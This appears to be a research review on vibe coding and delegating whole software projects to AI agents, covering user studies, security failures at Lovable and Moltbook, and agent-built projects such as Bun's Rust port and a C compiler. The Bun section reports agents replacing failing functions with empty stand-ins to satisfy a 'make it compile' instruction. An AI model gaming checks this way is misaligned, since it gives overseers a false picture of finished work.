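*Building Software by Rolling the Dice* (Chou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) deliberately included people without that expertise. The study used 13 YouTube videos of people giving opinions on vibe coding and seven of people building something. The building videos included about 16 hours of building and 254 prompts. Two of the seven builders were not professional programmers.

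Five of the seven accepted every change the AI made, and three never looked at the code. One of those three worked on a web app for almost five hours without opening a file. This person pasted an error message into 43 of 79 prompts, and 31 prompts in a row, sent over about an hour, contained only an error message. A professional checked the code after 28 of 54 prompts and pasted in errors only five times.

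Chou and colleagues call repeating a request without adding any information "rolling the dice". Two of the three people who never read the code did this in nearly 40% of their prompts, while the other participants typically stayed under 20%. The third person was in the lower group and had a background that suited the project. Knowing the subject may therefore matter as much as reading the code, but seven people are too few to separate the two effects.

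One builder, who pasted 31 errors in a row, had little faith in the AI. He or she complained of getting the same errors repeatedly, yet switched on a setting that let the agent run commands without permission. Chou and colleagues call this unwilling trust. Other people trusted the AI selectively. One professional let it write untidy styling code, but worded a request for tests carefully to avoid getting tests that could never fail. Some accepted everything as part of the show. One told his viewers, "let's go ahead and accept all without even reading", but what he did for an audience is poor evidence of how he works off camera.

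People who lack technical knowledge can also ask for the wrong thing. When two operations running at the same time interfered with each other, the builder who never opened a file suggested adding delays before the app wrote to its database. The standard solution is a lock, which makes one operation wait for the other to finish. Double bookings at the clinic are a similar fault, and a delay might make them rarer without preventing them.

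All seven builders usually refined the first version they received instead of asking for a different one. Chou and colleagues take this as a sign of design fixation and warn that a poor early choice of architecture could affect the whole project. This habit also leaves few rejected alternatives to list in a decision record.

### Professionals inside and outside their own field

For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), Huang, Reyna and colleagues watched 13 experienced developers use agents for 45 minutes each on tasks the developers chose, and then interviewed them. They also surveyed 99 others. They did both between August and October 2025.

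Nine of the 13 developers reviewed every change the agent made. According to the paper, all nine were working in areas they knew well, although another passage lists one of them as working outside their usual field. Three developers had unfamiliar tasks and did not necessarily read the code. They watched the agent's decisions and the program's behaviour instead, and two of them refused to let the agent install certain packages. The last developer wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain how the existing program worked.

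The paper's title is therefore too general. These professionals controlled the code closely where they could judge it, but outside their field they relied more on how the program behaved, as vibe coders do. The clinic's owner is always outside her field when she builds software. The developers knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful than usual.

In the survey, 28 people described agents as suitable for following a well-defined plan, and two described them as unsuitable. For business rules and other work that needs knowledge of the field, two called agents suitable and 15 called them unsuitable. Seven people called agents unsuitable for vague or open-ended tasks, and nobody called them suitable. The counts come from open-ended answers, so most respondents said nothing either way on a given task. Huang and colleagues recruited people active in AI-related projects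 on GitHub, and only 6% of those they contacted replied. These enthusiasts seem more likely to overrate agents than underrate them, so their doubts about business rules deserve some weight, at least for the agents of 2025.

### Who writes a plan, and where it ends up

Two of Chou and colleagues' seven builders prepared detailed requirements before starting. One pasted the whole document into the AI. The other wrote his requirements with the AI's help, but still thought of new rules for his game after seeing it run. Speakers in three of the opinion videos recommended detailed requirements, and one said this reduces later corrections. Another speaker knew that advice but found that many questions came up only when the AI had to build something.

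One programmer in the videos Sarkar and Drosos studied drew a diagram of his app and had a separate tool turn his requirements into a plan. He then had to correct the plan because it named an outdated version of the framework he was using.

Professionals planned more, but often didn't keep the plan. Of the 13 developers Huang and colleagues observed, 11 wrote a plan or revised one the agent had drafted, and only three saved plans as files. Seven of the 13 told the agent what a feature was for, but only two of those seven saved plans. Some may have recorded the purpose elsewhere, such as in a commit message, which a 45-minute session might not show. Still, they had already explained the purpose in their prompts, so preserving it would have taken little more than copying a sentence into the project.

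People gave several reasons for not writing more beforehand. A programmer adding a matchmaking feature to her gaming site wondered how the AI could provide "what I want if I don't even know". A builder in Chou and colleagues' study saw no point in maintaining the result and said, "I have no care about this code." Another, who was making a 3D game, did not know enough about game engines to tell the AI what to do. He also lost track of his own requests, asking for a 30-by-30 tile grid and later asking why a 20-tile grid was missing.

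Agents can do some of this writing. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* used them to draft and check requirements documents, and one used them to catch up on changes to the code after paternity leave.

### How much checking people report

*Vibe Coding in Practice*, by Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, reviews 101 articles, blog posts and other informal sources published between 2022 and 2025. (A different study with the same name scanned seven products.) The researchers extracted 518 passages about what people did and thought. Of the 140 about motives, 62% concerned speed and 14% the chance to build software without being a programmer.

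The 132 passages about quality checks break down as follows:

| What the passage describes | Share |
|---|---|
| Skipping tests and review | 36% |
| Testing or editing the code by hand | 29% |
| Trusting the code without checking it | 18% |
| Leaving the checks to the AI | 10% |
| Something else | 7% |

Many people seem to know what they are giving up, because 68% of the passages about code quality described it as fast but flawed.

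The study found little checking partly because of how it selected its sources. Fawzy and colleagues looked for accounts of people who did little testing or review, and excluded experienced developers who checked their code carefully. The percentages are shares of passages, not people. One article could supply several passages, and some passages are a reporter's remarks about what others do.

Surveys of developers in general find more checking, but it is far from universal. In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it has an interest in this result. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of 203 people who use coding agents, with separate questions about the actions agents take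 while they work. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. A developer could read every line of the clinic's new code and still miss a command that changes its live database.

It is harder to say how many professionals build whole projects this way. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reported that nearly 72% of developers did not vibe code in their professional work. In the Sonar survey, 48% said that they, their team or their company had used AI to create new projects with mostly AI-generated code. Sonar's question covers more people and a looser practice, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show growth. Among Sonar's respondents, 62% rated the tools very or extremely effective for new projects, compared with 42% for adding or updating features in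 existing code.

Students are a useful comparison because their teachers test what they understand. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites a study in which students with coding agents did better on their tasks at first but understood the code less well. Fawzy and colleagues cite another, by Zi and colleagues, in which beginners succeeded at only 32.5% of tasks that tested their understanding of AI-written code. Chou and colleagues cite a study in which more experienced students gave AI more exact instructions and stepped in when necessary.

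### Feeling faster and being faster

Speed is the most common motive, but few of the people who report it have timed themselves. Siddeeq and colleagues found 69 sources specifically about vibe coding that report on short-term productivity. Only 21 of them measured it, while 35 reported people's impressions and 13 simply asserted an effect.

Measurements can contradict the usual impression that AI makes developers faster. Huang and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers worked 19% more slowly when they were allowed to use AI. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites a more favourable field study at Microsoft, in which developers who adopted Claude Code or GitHub's command-line agent had a lasting increase in merged pull requests. However, pull requests can be any size, so the increase does not show how much time the developers saved.

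Most of the sessions and interviews date from 2025, and people now delegate more. Askayo (2026), in *The Hype Meets the Data*, a blogger's summary of a survey of 7,258 web developers, reports that the average share of their code written by AI doubled in a year from about 28%. The programmers in Sarkar and Drosos's videos could glance at each change as it arrived. A person who comes back after 40 minutes to a finished application has far more to review and may have less idea of how the agent built it.

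### Noticing that nobody understands the code

For *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 sources in which software professionals write about losing their understanding of the systems they build. The sources were published between February 2025 and September 2026, and most are articles by individual practitioners. The review does not include how common each experience was. Storey, who popularised the idea of cognitive debt, is a co-author, and the number of articles peaked in the month after her blog post about it. The researchers left out articles that only repeated her position, but many of the rest respond to it, so their agreement with her is not independent support.

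According to these accounts, the loss is easy to miss while the code works and passes its tests. People notice it when they have to change the code or fix a failure. They find they can't explain code they approved, or they start avoiding parts of the system they no longer trust. One writer lists milder signs, such as shallower reviews and pasting an error into the chat without first guessing its cause. Teams may also see it in their records if failures take longer to repair or more changes go wrong.

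The reported problems are mostly lost time and lost confidence. One source describes a ten-minute repair becoming a four-hour investigation because nobody understands the system, though this reads more like an illustration than a measurement. According to another, the time saved writing code went into reviewing it, so features took as long to deliver as before. Newcomers learn more slowly when no colleague can explain why the code is as it is, and some developers describe anxiety they did not feel when they wrote the code themselves.

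Many of the proposed remedies force people to slow down. Under a "comprehension gate", developers must explain a change before it becomes part of the project. In one version, an agent quizzes them and blocks the commit until they can explain the change. Other writers limit each change to what a person can review in one sitting, or have two developers retype a complicated piece of code together. Several recommend writing down why the team chose an approach and what alternatives it considered. Some writers find it useful to ask an AI to explain the code afterwards, but one warns that the AI may confidently invent a reason, and another treats its explanations only as a starting point for the team's own decision.

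Most of this advice assumes a team of programmers. The clinic's owner could not pass a quiz on her app's code, and she has no colleague to retype it with. She could follow the suggestion to count how many of a system's rules have no known reason. She would need a plain-language list of the rules, such as the 15-minute limit, and somebody who remembers where each one came from. Tavantzis and colleagues propose testing whether this count predicts how well developers can change the software.

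### Advice that few people have tested

The wider literature on vibe coding also contains more advice than evidence. Siddeeq and colleagues counted 272 mentions of safeguards in 151 sources. Of these, 149 (55%) were only recommendations, 85 (31%) described somebody using the safeguard, and 38 (14%) reported tests of whether it worked.

Of those 38 tests, 16 showed a benefit from the safeguard, eight had mixed results, and ten gave no separate result for it. In the other four, the safeguard failed or left the problem in place. All four involved automated checks, including a case where the code passed its functional tests but still had security problems. Some of the benefits came from tests of a whole tool that included the safeguard, so another part of the tool may have caused them.

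Software checks and human review accounted for 37 of the 38 tests, and the other examined running code in a restricted environment. Of the safeguards listed, tracing where generated code came from is the closest to keeping a written record. Twenty-five sources mentioned it, but none of the tests examined it.

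## Case reports: failures and successes of whole-project delegation

Case reports follow one project from the first request to the result. Surveys, which collect what many people say about their projects, seldom do this. The most useful case reports come from people who built the software or found its faults.

### Written requirements that the code left out

*Context Before Code* (Shuvo, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that a small team built by prompting a language model. In the first, project teams upload documents and teach a shared AI assistant through chat. Many organisations use the same installation, so each project's documents and the assistant's memory of them must stay separate from those of other projects. The second system answers questions from students and researchers, and it must use only documents that the person asking has permission to read.

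Unlike the clinic's owner, the team discussed both systems with their stakeholders and wrote down the requirements, including non-functional ones, before any coding began. Projects had to stay separate, only administrators could do certain things, and slow jobs had to run in the background.

The model's early code broke several of these rules. The first system looked up records without checking which project they belonged to, so users in one project might have read another's data. It also updated the assistant's memory while the user waited, although the requirements called for background processing. The second system likewise processed uploads while the user waited, and large ones made it slow to respond. It also printed citations without checking that they matched the answers.

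Shuvo and colleagues explain this in two ways that don't quite agree. They write that separation rules, role checks and background processing were usually absent unless somebody specified them, which suggests that the prompts left them out. But they also write that the developers' prompts included constraints of this kind, and that the generated code frequently didn't follow them. They don't match individual faults to prompts, so a reader can't tell how often a requirement was missing from the prompt and how often the model failed to follow one that was there.

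The written requirements were useful in either case because the team used them to decide what to test. The developers created several organisations and tried to reach one project's data from another, both through the interface and by sending requests directly. They tried administrator actions from ordinary accounts, and they started several slow jobs at once to see whether the system still responded.

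The assistant learns from chat, so somebody had to decide when it should permanently remember a remark and what should happen when two sources contradict each other. The model had no convention to follow for this choice. In the finished system, a contradiction opens a ticket and stops further learning until an administrator resolves it.

The researchers built both systems themselves and later reconstructed what happened from code histories, prompts and logs. They didn't count the faults or compare their team with one that had no written requirements.

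In *Vibe Coding in Practice*, the study that scanned seven products, some of the same researchers had earlier described a case that looks more like a lost decision. The AI regenerated one service in a system of several cooperating services and changed its login method from signed tokens to session cookies. Requests across the dependent services began to fail. Either method can work if every service uses it. A one-line decision record might have prevented the change, and a test that ran all the services together would have caught it at once.

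In another of their projects, a screen didn't show its results correctly. Each time they asked for a fix, the model added hundreds of lines of code, including new debugging panels, but the fault remained. Somebody eventually read the code and found a simple mismatch between the part that sent the results and the part that displayed them.

### Lovable and the missing access rules

On 20 March 2025, Matt Palmer was looking at Linkable, a site built with Lovable that turns a LinkedIn profile into a personal web page. Palmer worked for Replit, one of Lovable's competitors. He reports in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) that he altered a request from his browser and received the site's whole table of users, with about 500 email addresses.

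The fault came from how these apps reach their data. A Lovable app runs mostly in the visitor's browser and queries a database directly, usually one hosted by Supabase. Every browser holds the same public key, so the key doesn't restrict access. All the protection comes from row-level security, which is a set of database rules that set which rows each person may read or change. A suitable rule for the clinic would release a booking only if its patient number matched that of the person asking. Without such a rule, anyone can change a request for one booking into a request for all of them.

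Palmer and his colleague Kody Low then wrote a script that opened the home pages of 1,645 apps in Lovable's public showcase and tried the same method. It worked on 170, about 10%. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys to paid services. The script never logged in or went beyond the home page, so it could have missed other vulnerabilities. But Palmer doesn't say how he separated private tables from those an owner meant to publish.

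The app owners' prompts are not public. The people who reported the problem to Lovable wrote in their formal notice that an app's access rules might be too lax by default "unless the user requests" stricter ones. Palmer suspected that many owners did not understand the setting.

The owners also had little chance to examine the architecture, because Lovable had chosen to give users direct access to the database before any customer wrote a prompt. Alex Stamos, then security chief at SentinelOne, says in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025) that it is better to keep users from accessing the database directly and have the application determine what each person may see and fetch only that. He thought a team could make direct access safe but that the odds of doing it correctly were "extremely low".

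By Palmer's account, Lovable first denied the problem, then deleted its posts about it and took the Linkable site down for a while. It acknowledged his email but gave no other reply. Albergotti reports that in April the company told users that sites built with its service were "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", though it also suggested that a person review any app holding sensitive data. That month another engineer announced that he had found home addresses and personal debts on Lovable sites in 47 minutes. When Palmer published his findings in May, Lovable said it was not yet where it wanted to be on security. NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), the US government's record of the flaw, lists it as disputed because Lovable says each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own app's data.

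That reply makes an owner responsible for a requirement she may never have heard of. Lovable later took on more of the checking itself. It released a security scanner in April 2025, but Palmer found that the scanner checked only whether a table had any access rule, so a rule that let everybody read everything would have passed. In June, Lovable acknowledged in *Secure Vibe Coding* (2025) that the scan sometimes missed incorrect settings, and introduced an AI reviewer to look for them.

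No scanner can determine whether an access rule is correct from the settings alone, because that depends on who should see the data. Settings that are right for the clinic's list of opening hours would be disastrous for its list of patients. Lovable (2026) now scans each app automatically before publication and keeps a "security memory", which owners can edit to explain what they are building. The scanner and the coding agent both use this small written record of requirements. Lovable says that in its own tests the memory made the scans more accurate and cut ignored findings by about 20%, but it does not describe the tests.

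Palmer's technical advisory, *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), recommends a check that would have exposed the gap without a scanner. The owner tries to fetch private data without signing in, then signs in as one user and tries to fetch another user's data. This takes a few minutes, and an owner who can't send such requests could ask an agent to do it. Palmer had a commercial reason to embarrass Lovable, but anyone could repeat his test, and the engineer who posted in April found the same weakness.

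In February 2026, according to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*, an entrepreneur named Taimur Khan examined an educational app from Lovable's showcase and found that its login check worked backwards, giving strangers full access and blocking signed-in users. The app exposed 18,697 user records. Unlike exposures caused by a rule nobody mentioned, this one involved a requirement that somebody, or the agent, had evidently thought of, but the code reversed it. Writing the rule down would have helped only if somebody had then tested the code against it.

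Lovable had a similar problem with its own service. In April 2026 a researcher showed that outsiders could read some users' chats with its agent. According to The Stack, the company explained that making a project "public" had originally made both its code and its chat public, while many users thought the word covered only the published app. Lovable later made chats private, but in February 2026 it accidentally reopened some of them while reorganising its permissions. Lovable is a professional software company, so people who can't program are not the only ones who use ambiguous words or break rules they have already set.

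### Moltbook

Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a social network where only AI agents would post, and it attracted a lot of attention within days. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said that he wrote none of the code and that his part was "a vision for the technical architecture", which AI then implemented.

Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, browsed the site as ordinary visitors and found the database key in the page's code within minutes (Wiz, *Hacking Moltbook*). Moltbook also used Supabase, so a visible key would have been harmless if the database had had access rules, but it had none. The researchers could read about 35,000 email addresses, 4,060 private conversations, and 1.5 million login tokens, which would have let them post as any agent on the site. Some of the conversations contained keys to users' OpenAI accounts. Anyone could read or change the data without logging in (Fortune,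 2026).

The repair took four rounds and was finished just under three hours after Wiz's report. Moltbook's team first protected the tables that held tokens and owners, then the messages and votes. Wiz found that strangers could still edit any post, and the team blocked that. Then Wiz found more open tables, including one with 29,631 email addresses of people who had signed up for a future product. Each repair dealt with the tables that somebody had just pointed out. The team could have protected all of them from the beginning with a general rule that nobody may read or change anything unless a stated exception allows it.

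The database also showed that the 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 people. Moltbook did not limit how many agents one person could register, and it did not check that an "agent" was an AI, so people could post by sending a simple request. The site was meant to be a place for AI agents, but its software did not enforce this. Wiz generously suggests that builders are still working out what identity should mean on such a site, which would make this a requirement that nobody yet knew how to state.

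Moltbook's team thanked Wiz for the report. According to a news-agency story carried by LexisNexis, Schlicht did not immediately respond to a request for comment, and Wiz's co-founder Ami Luttwak called the flaw a classic byproduct of vibe coding. The public facts don't quite establish that vibe coding was the cause. Schlicht has not published his prompts, so he may have asked for access rules and not received them, or he may never have thought of them. Programmers working by hand also leave databases open. The flaw would have been easy to find, since one request from someone who wasn't signed in was enough to reveal it.

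### Half a million lines of Bun

Bun runs JavaScript programs and includes many of the tools that JavaScript developers use. Its first version was written in Zig, which requires programmers to release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and leaks. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the job took 11 days. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used a version of Claude Fable 5 that was not yet on sale.

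As in Epoch AI's MirrorCode tests, an existing program served as the specification, but here the agents could also read its code. Bun also had a test suite with more than a million checks. The tests are written in TypeScript, not Zig, so they could run unchanged against the new version.

Sumner added more written instructions anyway. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. Gergely Orosz, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, says the guide was 600 lines long and quotes some of its rules. One forbids a popular Rust style of handling simultaneous work because the Zig version did not use it. A second file recorded how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Sumner read both, then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

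At the busiest times, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong. Sumner watched the output, and when something went wrong, he usually changed the instructions rather than the code. He merged the new version once every test passed on every platform and he had confirmed that the tests were actually running.

He had already made the choices that shaped the project. He picked Rust over C++ and over a stricter style of Zig, decided to translate everything at once, and kept the old architecture so that his team could still maintain the result.

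His instructions still had gaps. When he asked the agents to make every part of the program compile, some of them swapped functions that had errors for empty stand-ins, which satisfied the request as worded. The agents also began writing long comments to justify workarounds, so he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

By July, users and developers had found 19 things that worked in the old version but failed in the new one, and the team had fixed them all. One failure came from a table of filenames that grows in blocks. The Zig code used blocks of 2,048 entries, but an agent wrote 64 and noted in a comment that this was a placeholder until a later phase. Nobody replaced it, so the largest number of filenames Bun could handle fell from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. The tests had passed because none of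 them used that many files. Agents had left similar notes on some of the insecure websites that Deng and colleagues audited, and nobody had acted on those either.

The new code is untidy by Rust's standards. About 4% of it is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler's memory guarantees don't fully apply, and Sumner expects to reduce that share gradually. But the new code closely resembles the Zig version, which his team already knew, and he says anyone who understands that version understands the translation. In Naur's terms, the people who held the program's theory were still there and could still use it.

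The translation kept the reasons that the Zig programmers had written down, but it had none to copy where they had left none. Sumner prints one function in both languages, and the same comment appears in each. The comment gives a developer's guess, beginning with "Presumably", about why TypeScript allows a certain clash of names.

The project used about $165,000 worth of computing at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June, and he says hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison (2026) found the version number of a then-unreleased Bun release in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports at least the claim that Anthropic was using it.

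Orosz thinks other teams could repeat the feat if they have an engineer who knows the program very well, a very strong test suite, and a willingness to spend money on an uncertain result. Most people who start from a one-sentence prompt have none of these.

### A C compiler from sixteen agents

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, gave his agents a harder job than the port, which had an old program to copy. They had to write a C compiler from scratch without internet access. His *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 produced 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, for just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working version of Linux for three kinds of processor, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

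Carlini's request was short. He wanted an optimising compiler that had no dependencies, was compatible with the widely used compiler GCC, could compile the Linux kernel and was designed to support several kinds of processor. He specified a few points of internal design and left the rest to the agents. But people had been defining what a C compiler should do for decades. The language has an official standard, large public test suites and millions of lines of working programs, and a compiler that mishandles them is wrong regardless of what its owner intended.

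Carlini spent most of his own effort on tests and feedback. He wrote that the check on the agents' work had to be nearly perfect, "otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem". He collected test suites, watched for mistakes and wrote new tests for the kinds of mistakes he saw.

The Linux kernel was hard to use as a test because it either works or doesn't, and all 16 agents kept getting stuck on the same bug. Carlini solved this by using GCC as a reference. His test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, those files were fine. If it failed, the problem was somewhere in those files, and compiling some of them with GCC narrowed it down. Different agents could then work on different files.

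Towards the end, new features frequently broke old ones, as they had in Sagenschneider's sixty changes to PetClinic. Carlini added automatic tests and stricter enforcement to stop new work from breaking existing code. This helped, but when he later tried to remove the compiler's remaining limitations, new features and repairs still often broke what already worked.

Some of those limitations were failures to meet requirements Carlini had stated. The compiler was supposed to depend on nothing else, but the agents could not make one piece of start-up code for Intel-type processors small enough. Linux allows 32 kilobytes for it, and theirs took more than 60. The compiler therefore uses GCC for that piece, which Carlini calls cheating. He had also asked for an optimising compiler and assigned one agent to make its output efficient, but the programs it compiles run less efficiently than those GCC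 compiles with all optimisation turned off. Agents may still fail to meet a clear, measurable requirement, but a person can use it to detect the failure.

He judged the code reasonable but well below what a Rust expert would write. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code separately and was generally impressed. One point Willison took from the review is that design and stewardship matter more once AI automates coding.

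The project kept better notes than most. Each agent began in a fresh environment with no memory of earlier sessions, so Carlini told the agents to maintain detailed guides and progress files. When stuck on a bug, they often kept a list of failed approaches, which human developers seldom write down. But the notes were meant to help the next agent continue the work, and Carlini does not say whether they explain the main design choices.

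The headline of InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) is roughly accurate. By his own account, Carlini wrote none of the compiler's code, but he kept changing the tests that determined what the agents did next.

### What the successful projects had

| Case | What defined a correct result | How people checked | Known problems |
|---|---|---|---|
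| Two systems in *Context Before Code* | Written requirements | Manual tests with several accounts, reading code, logs | Missing separation and background work, found and corrected by the team |
| Apps built with Lovable | Owners' prompts, which are not public | No effective test of the access rules | 170 of 1,645 showcased apps exposed data |
| Moltbook | Founder's prompts, which are not public | No effective test of the access rules | Anyone could read and change the database |
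| Bun in Rust | The old program and its tests | More than a million automatic checks, reviewing agents, one expert | 19 known regressions by July, all fixed |
| C compiler | The behaviour of GCC, test suites, existing C programs | Automatic tests and comparison with GCC | Inefficient output, some programs fail to compile |

The projects that went well had testable requirements and someone who tested the software against them. Size alone did not decide the outcome. The Bun port is enormous and went into daily use with few complaints, while Linkable, which did one small job, leaked its users' addresses.

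The project in *Context Before Code* had written requirements, but the early code still violated them, so writing them down was not enough. Tests caught the faults, but the developers could design those tests only because they knew what the system was supposed to do.

The statement doesn't have to be long. Moltbook would have been much safer with one sentence, "A visitor who has not signed in can read public posts and do nothing else", and a test to check that other actions were blocked. Bun needed the million checks in its suite because it does so many things, but the clinic's app might need only a few dozen.

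Other differences between the cases could account for much of the contrast. Sumner and Carlini are experts who could tell when an agent's work looked wrong, and they had far more computing power than a typical owner. They also used stronger models than were available when Palmer scanned Lovable's showcase in March 2025. The programs differ too. A C compiler stores no patient records, so it doesn't need a rule about who may read them, which is the kind of rule Moltbook got wrong.

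Existing programs and test suites also define only part of what an owner might care about. The filename limit in Bun was visible in the old code, but no test measured it. GCC can show whether a compiled kernel works, but not whether a Rust programmer will find the new compiler pleasant to maintain. None of these case reports covers a long enough period to show what happens after the people who remember the reasons behind the software have left.

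### Why the cases cannot give a rate

Readers can learn almost nothing about how often such projects fail from a handful of well-known failures. The number of published cases depends on how many projects exist, how many have a serious flaw, and how likely anyone is to find a flaw and write about it. Suppose there are a million apps. If 1% have a serious flaw and one flawed app in 2,000 is reported, there will be five published cases. There will also be five if half of the apps are flawed and one flawed app in 100,000 is reported.

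Failures in well-known projects are also more likely to be reported. Wiz examined Moltbook because it was being widely discussed. The same open database in a clinic's booking app might go unnoticed for years, or the first person to notice it might not want to publish the finding.

Reports of successes are selected in a similar way. Sumner did not expect the port to work at first, and if he had given up after a week, he might have written a much shorter post or none at all. He and Carlini both work for the company that makes the model. Carlini does report some failures, because he gave the same task to earlier models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program. Those attempts are better evidence of how quickly the models improved than of how often an ordinary project succeeds.

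Palmer's scan is the only case here with a known total from which to calculate how often flaws occurred, but it covered only the 1,645 apps in Lovable's showcase in one week of March 2025, and the script looked for one kind of flaw. The audit of 200 randomly chosen live sites gives a better estimate of how common such flaws are.

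## Tests of writing things down

Sumner could check his agents' work against an old program, and Carlini could check his against GCC. The clinic's owner has no comparable program, so she or her agent would have to write the missing documents first. Researchers have tried several kinds of documents, including full specifications, short notes for agents and rules that a program can check. Most of their experiments measure whether the agent's next piece of code works, which is only part of what the documents are for.

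### Specification before code

In spec-driven development, a person and an agent write a specification first, and the agent builds from it. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, found specification files in more than 73,000 public GitHub projects, nearly all of them added since the start of 2025. For the clinic, the work would go roughly like this:

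1. Clarify. The agent asks about gaps in the request, such as how late a patient may cancel.
2. Specify. It writes down what the app must do, with conditions somebody can test, such as "A patient who cancels 23 hours before a visit pays the fee."
3. Plan. It proposes a database, divides the app into parts and decides where to enforce the access rules.
4. Divide into tasks. It lists the jobs in order, such as creating the bookings table and then testing it with two patients.
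5. Build. It carries out the tasks and runs the tests.

The owner should read and correct each document before the agent continues. GitHub's Spec Kit, a free toolkit, has commands for these stages. According to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), "specify" turns a person's goals into spec.md, "plan" adds the technical choices, "analyze" looks for gaps and contradictions between the documents, and "implement" starts the coding. Amazon's Kiro, a code editor with a built-in agent, produces requirements.md, design.md and tasks.md.

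*Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (Alenezi, 2026) describes three levels of rigour in how teams use a specification. A team may use it only to start the work, keep it up to date alongside the code, or treat it as the real source and regenerate the code from it.

People often don't follow the instructions. Spec Kit and a similar tool, OpenSpec, come with instructions to keep technical detail out of the specification, but Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 78% of specifications in 266 active projects contain some. Three-quarters of those name particular functions, files, library versions or similar details, which can change when somebody tidies the code, even if the app behaves as before. People also use the method mainly for new features and skip it for small changes and urgent repairs. If the clinic's owner changes the cancellation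 deadline in a hurry, the new rule may never reach the specification.

### Whether the code gets better

The largest claims come from toolmakers and from companies' own projects. Spec Kit reportedly cut the human effort of preparing requirements, designs and test plans from about 12 hours to 15 minutes, plus the agent's running time. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* notes that nobody had independently checked this by April 2026. Even if the figure is right, it shows only that the documents are quick to produce. Alenezi cites company case studies in which security defects fell by 73% and time to market halved, but these are single cases, and other teams would need to repeat the results.

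Controlled comparisons are scarcer and test narrower versions of the idea. In ReqClarifyBench, a requirements document improved the agent's code even when the agent wrote the document without asking the user anything. *SpecFirst* (2026) tested agents on 200 tasks in which they build a program after probing how a finished one behaves. Writing down the behaviour before coding raised the share of tests passed by 7% to 21% across four models. The agents also started coding earlier and kept at it longer, instead of switching back and forth between probing and coding.

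Neither experiment compared Spec Kit or Kiro with a person's ordinary prompts. *Spec Kit Agents* (2026) tested an extended version of Spec Kit on 300 repair tasks, with and without extra steps that check the documents against the existing code. Those steps raised the success rate from 56.5% to 58.2%, or about five more repairs. The paper also compares these scores with the best earlier results, but the systems that produced those results can differ in other ways besides their use of specifications.

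Most of the 21 people Agarwal and colleagues interviewed thought that specifications made agents more reliable, but they could not separate this effect from that of better models. One team reported on Reddit that it had compared working with and without specifications. Runs with specifications used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long, and the team wrote, "We couldn't prove it improved the code." The extra expense would hardly matter to the clinic's owner, because tripling a $22 bill adds $44, and finding one wrong rule about patient records would be worth that.

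Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the benefit of writing a specification may come more from people working out what they want before they delegate than from the agent having the document. They propose comparing three groups: one whose agent receives the specification, one that writes a specification but withholds it from the agent, and one that has none. Their explanation can't be complete, because documents also helped in experiments where no real person had to work out what they wanted. But it would apply to the clinic's owner, who may not think about parents' bookings until she reads a draft that leaves them out.

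She could judge the draft's cancellation rule but not its choice of database. *Practical Implementation Report on Introducing Spec-Driven Development Using AI Agents* (2026), which describes a university course, concludes that spec-driven development requires more expertise than vibe coding.

### Three experiments on context files

A context file such as AGENTS.md is much shorter than a full set of specifications, and an agent loads it at the start of every session. In three experiments, agents were given the same tasks with and without such files, and the results seem to disagree.

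*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured time and tokens. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measured success and cost, and compared files written by developers with files written by agents. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tried both putting the whole file in the prompt and letting the agent look up topics in a small wiki.

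| | Lulla and colleagues | Gloaguen and colleagues | Khatri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Codex | Claude Code, Codex, Qwen Code | Claude Code, Codex |
| Tasks | 124 small changes in 10 projects | 300 from popular projects, 138 from 12 lesser-known ones | 17 changes in 3 projects |
| Success | Not measured | No significant change | No measurable change |
| Time or cost | Median time down 29%, output tokens down 17% | Cost up 20% to 23% with agents' files, by at most 19% with developers' files | Mostly unchanged |

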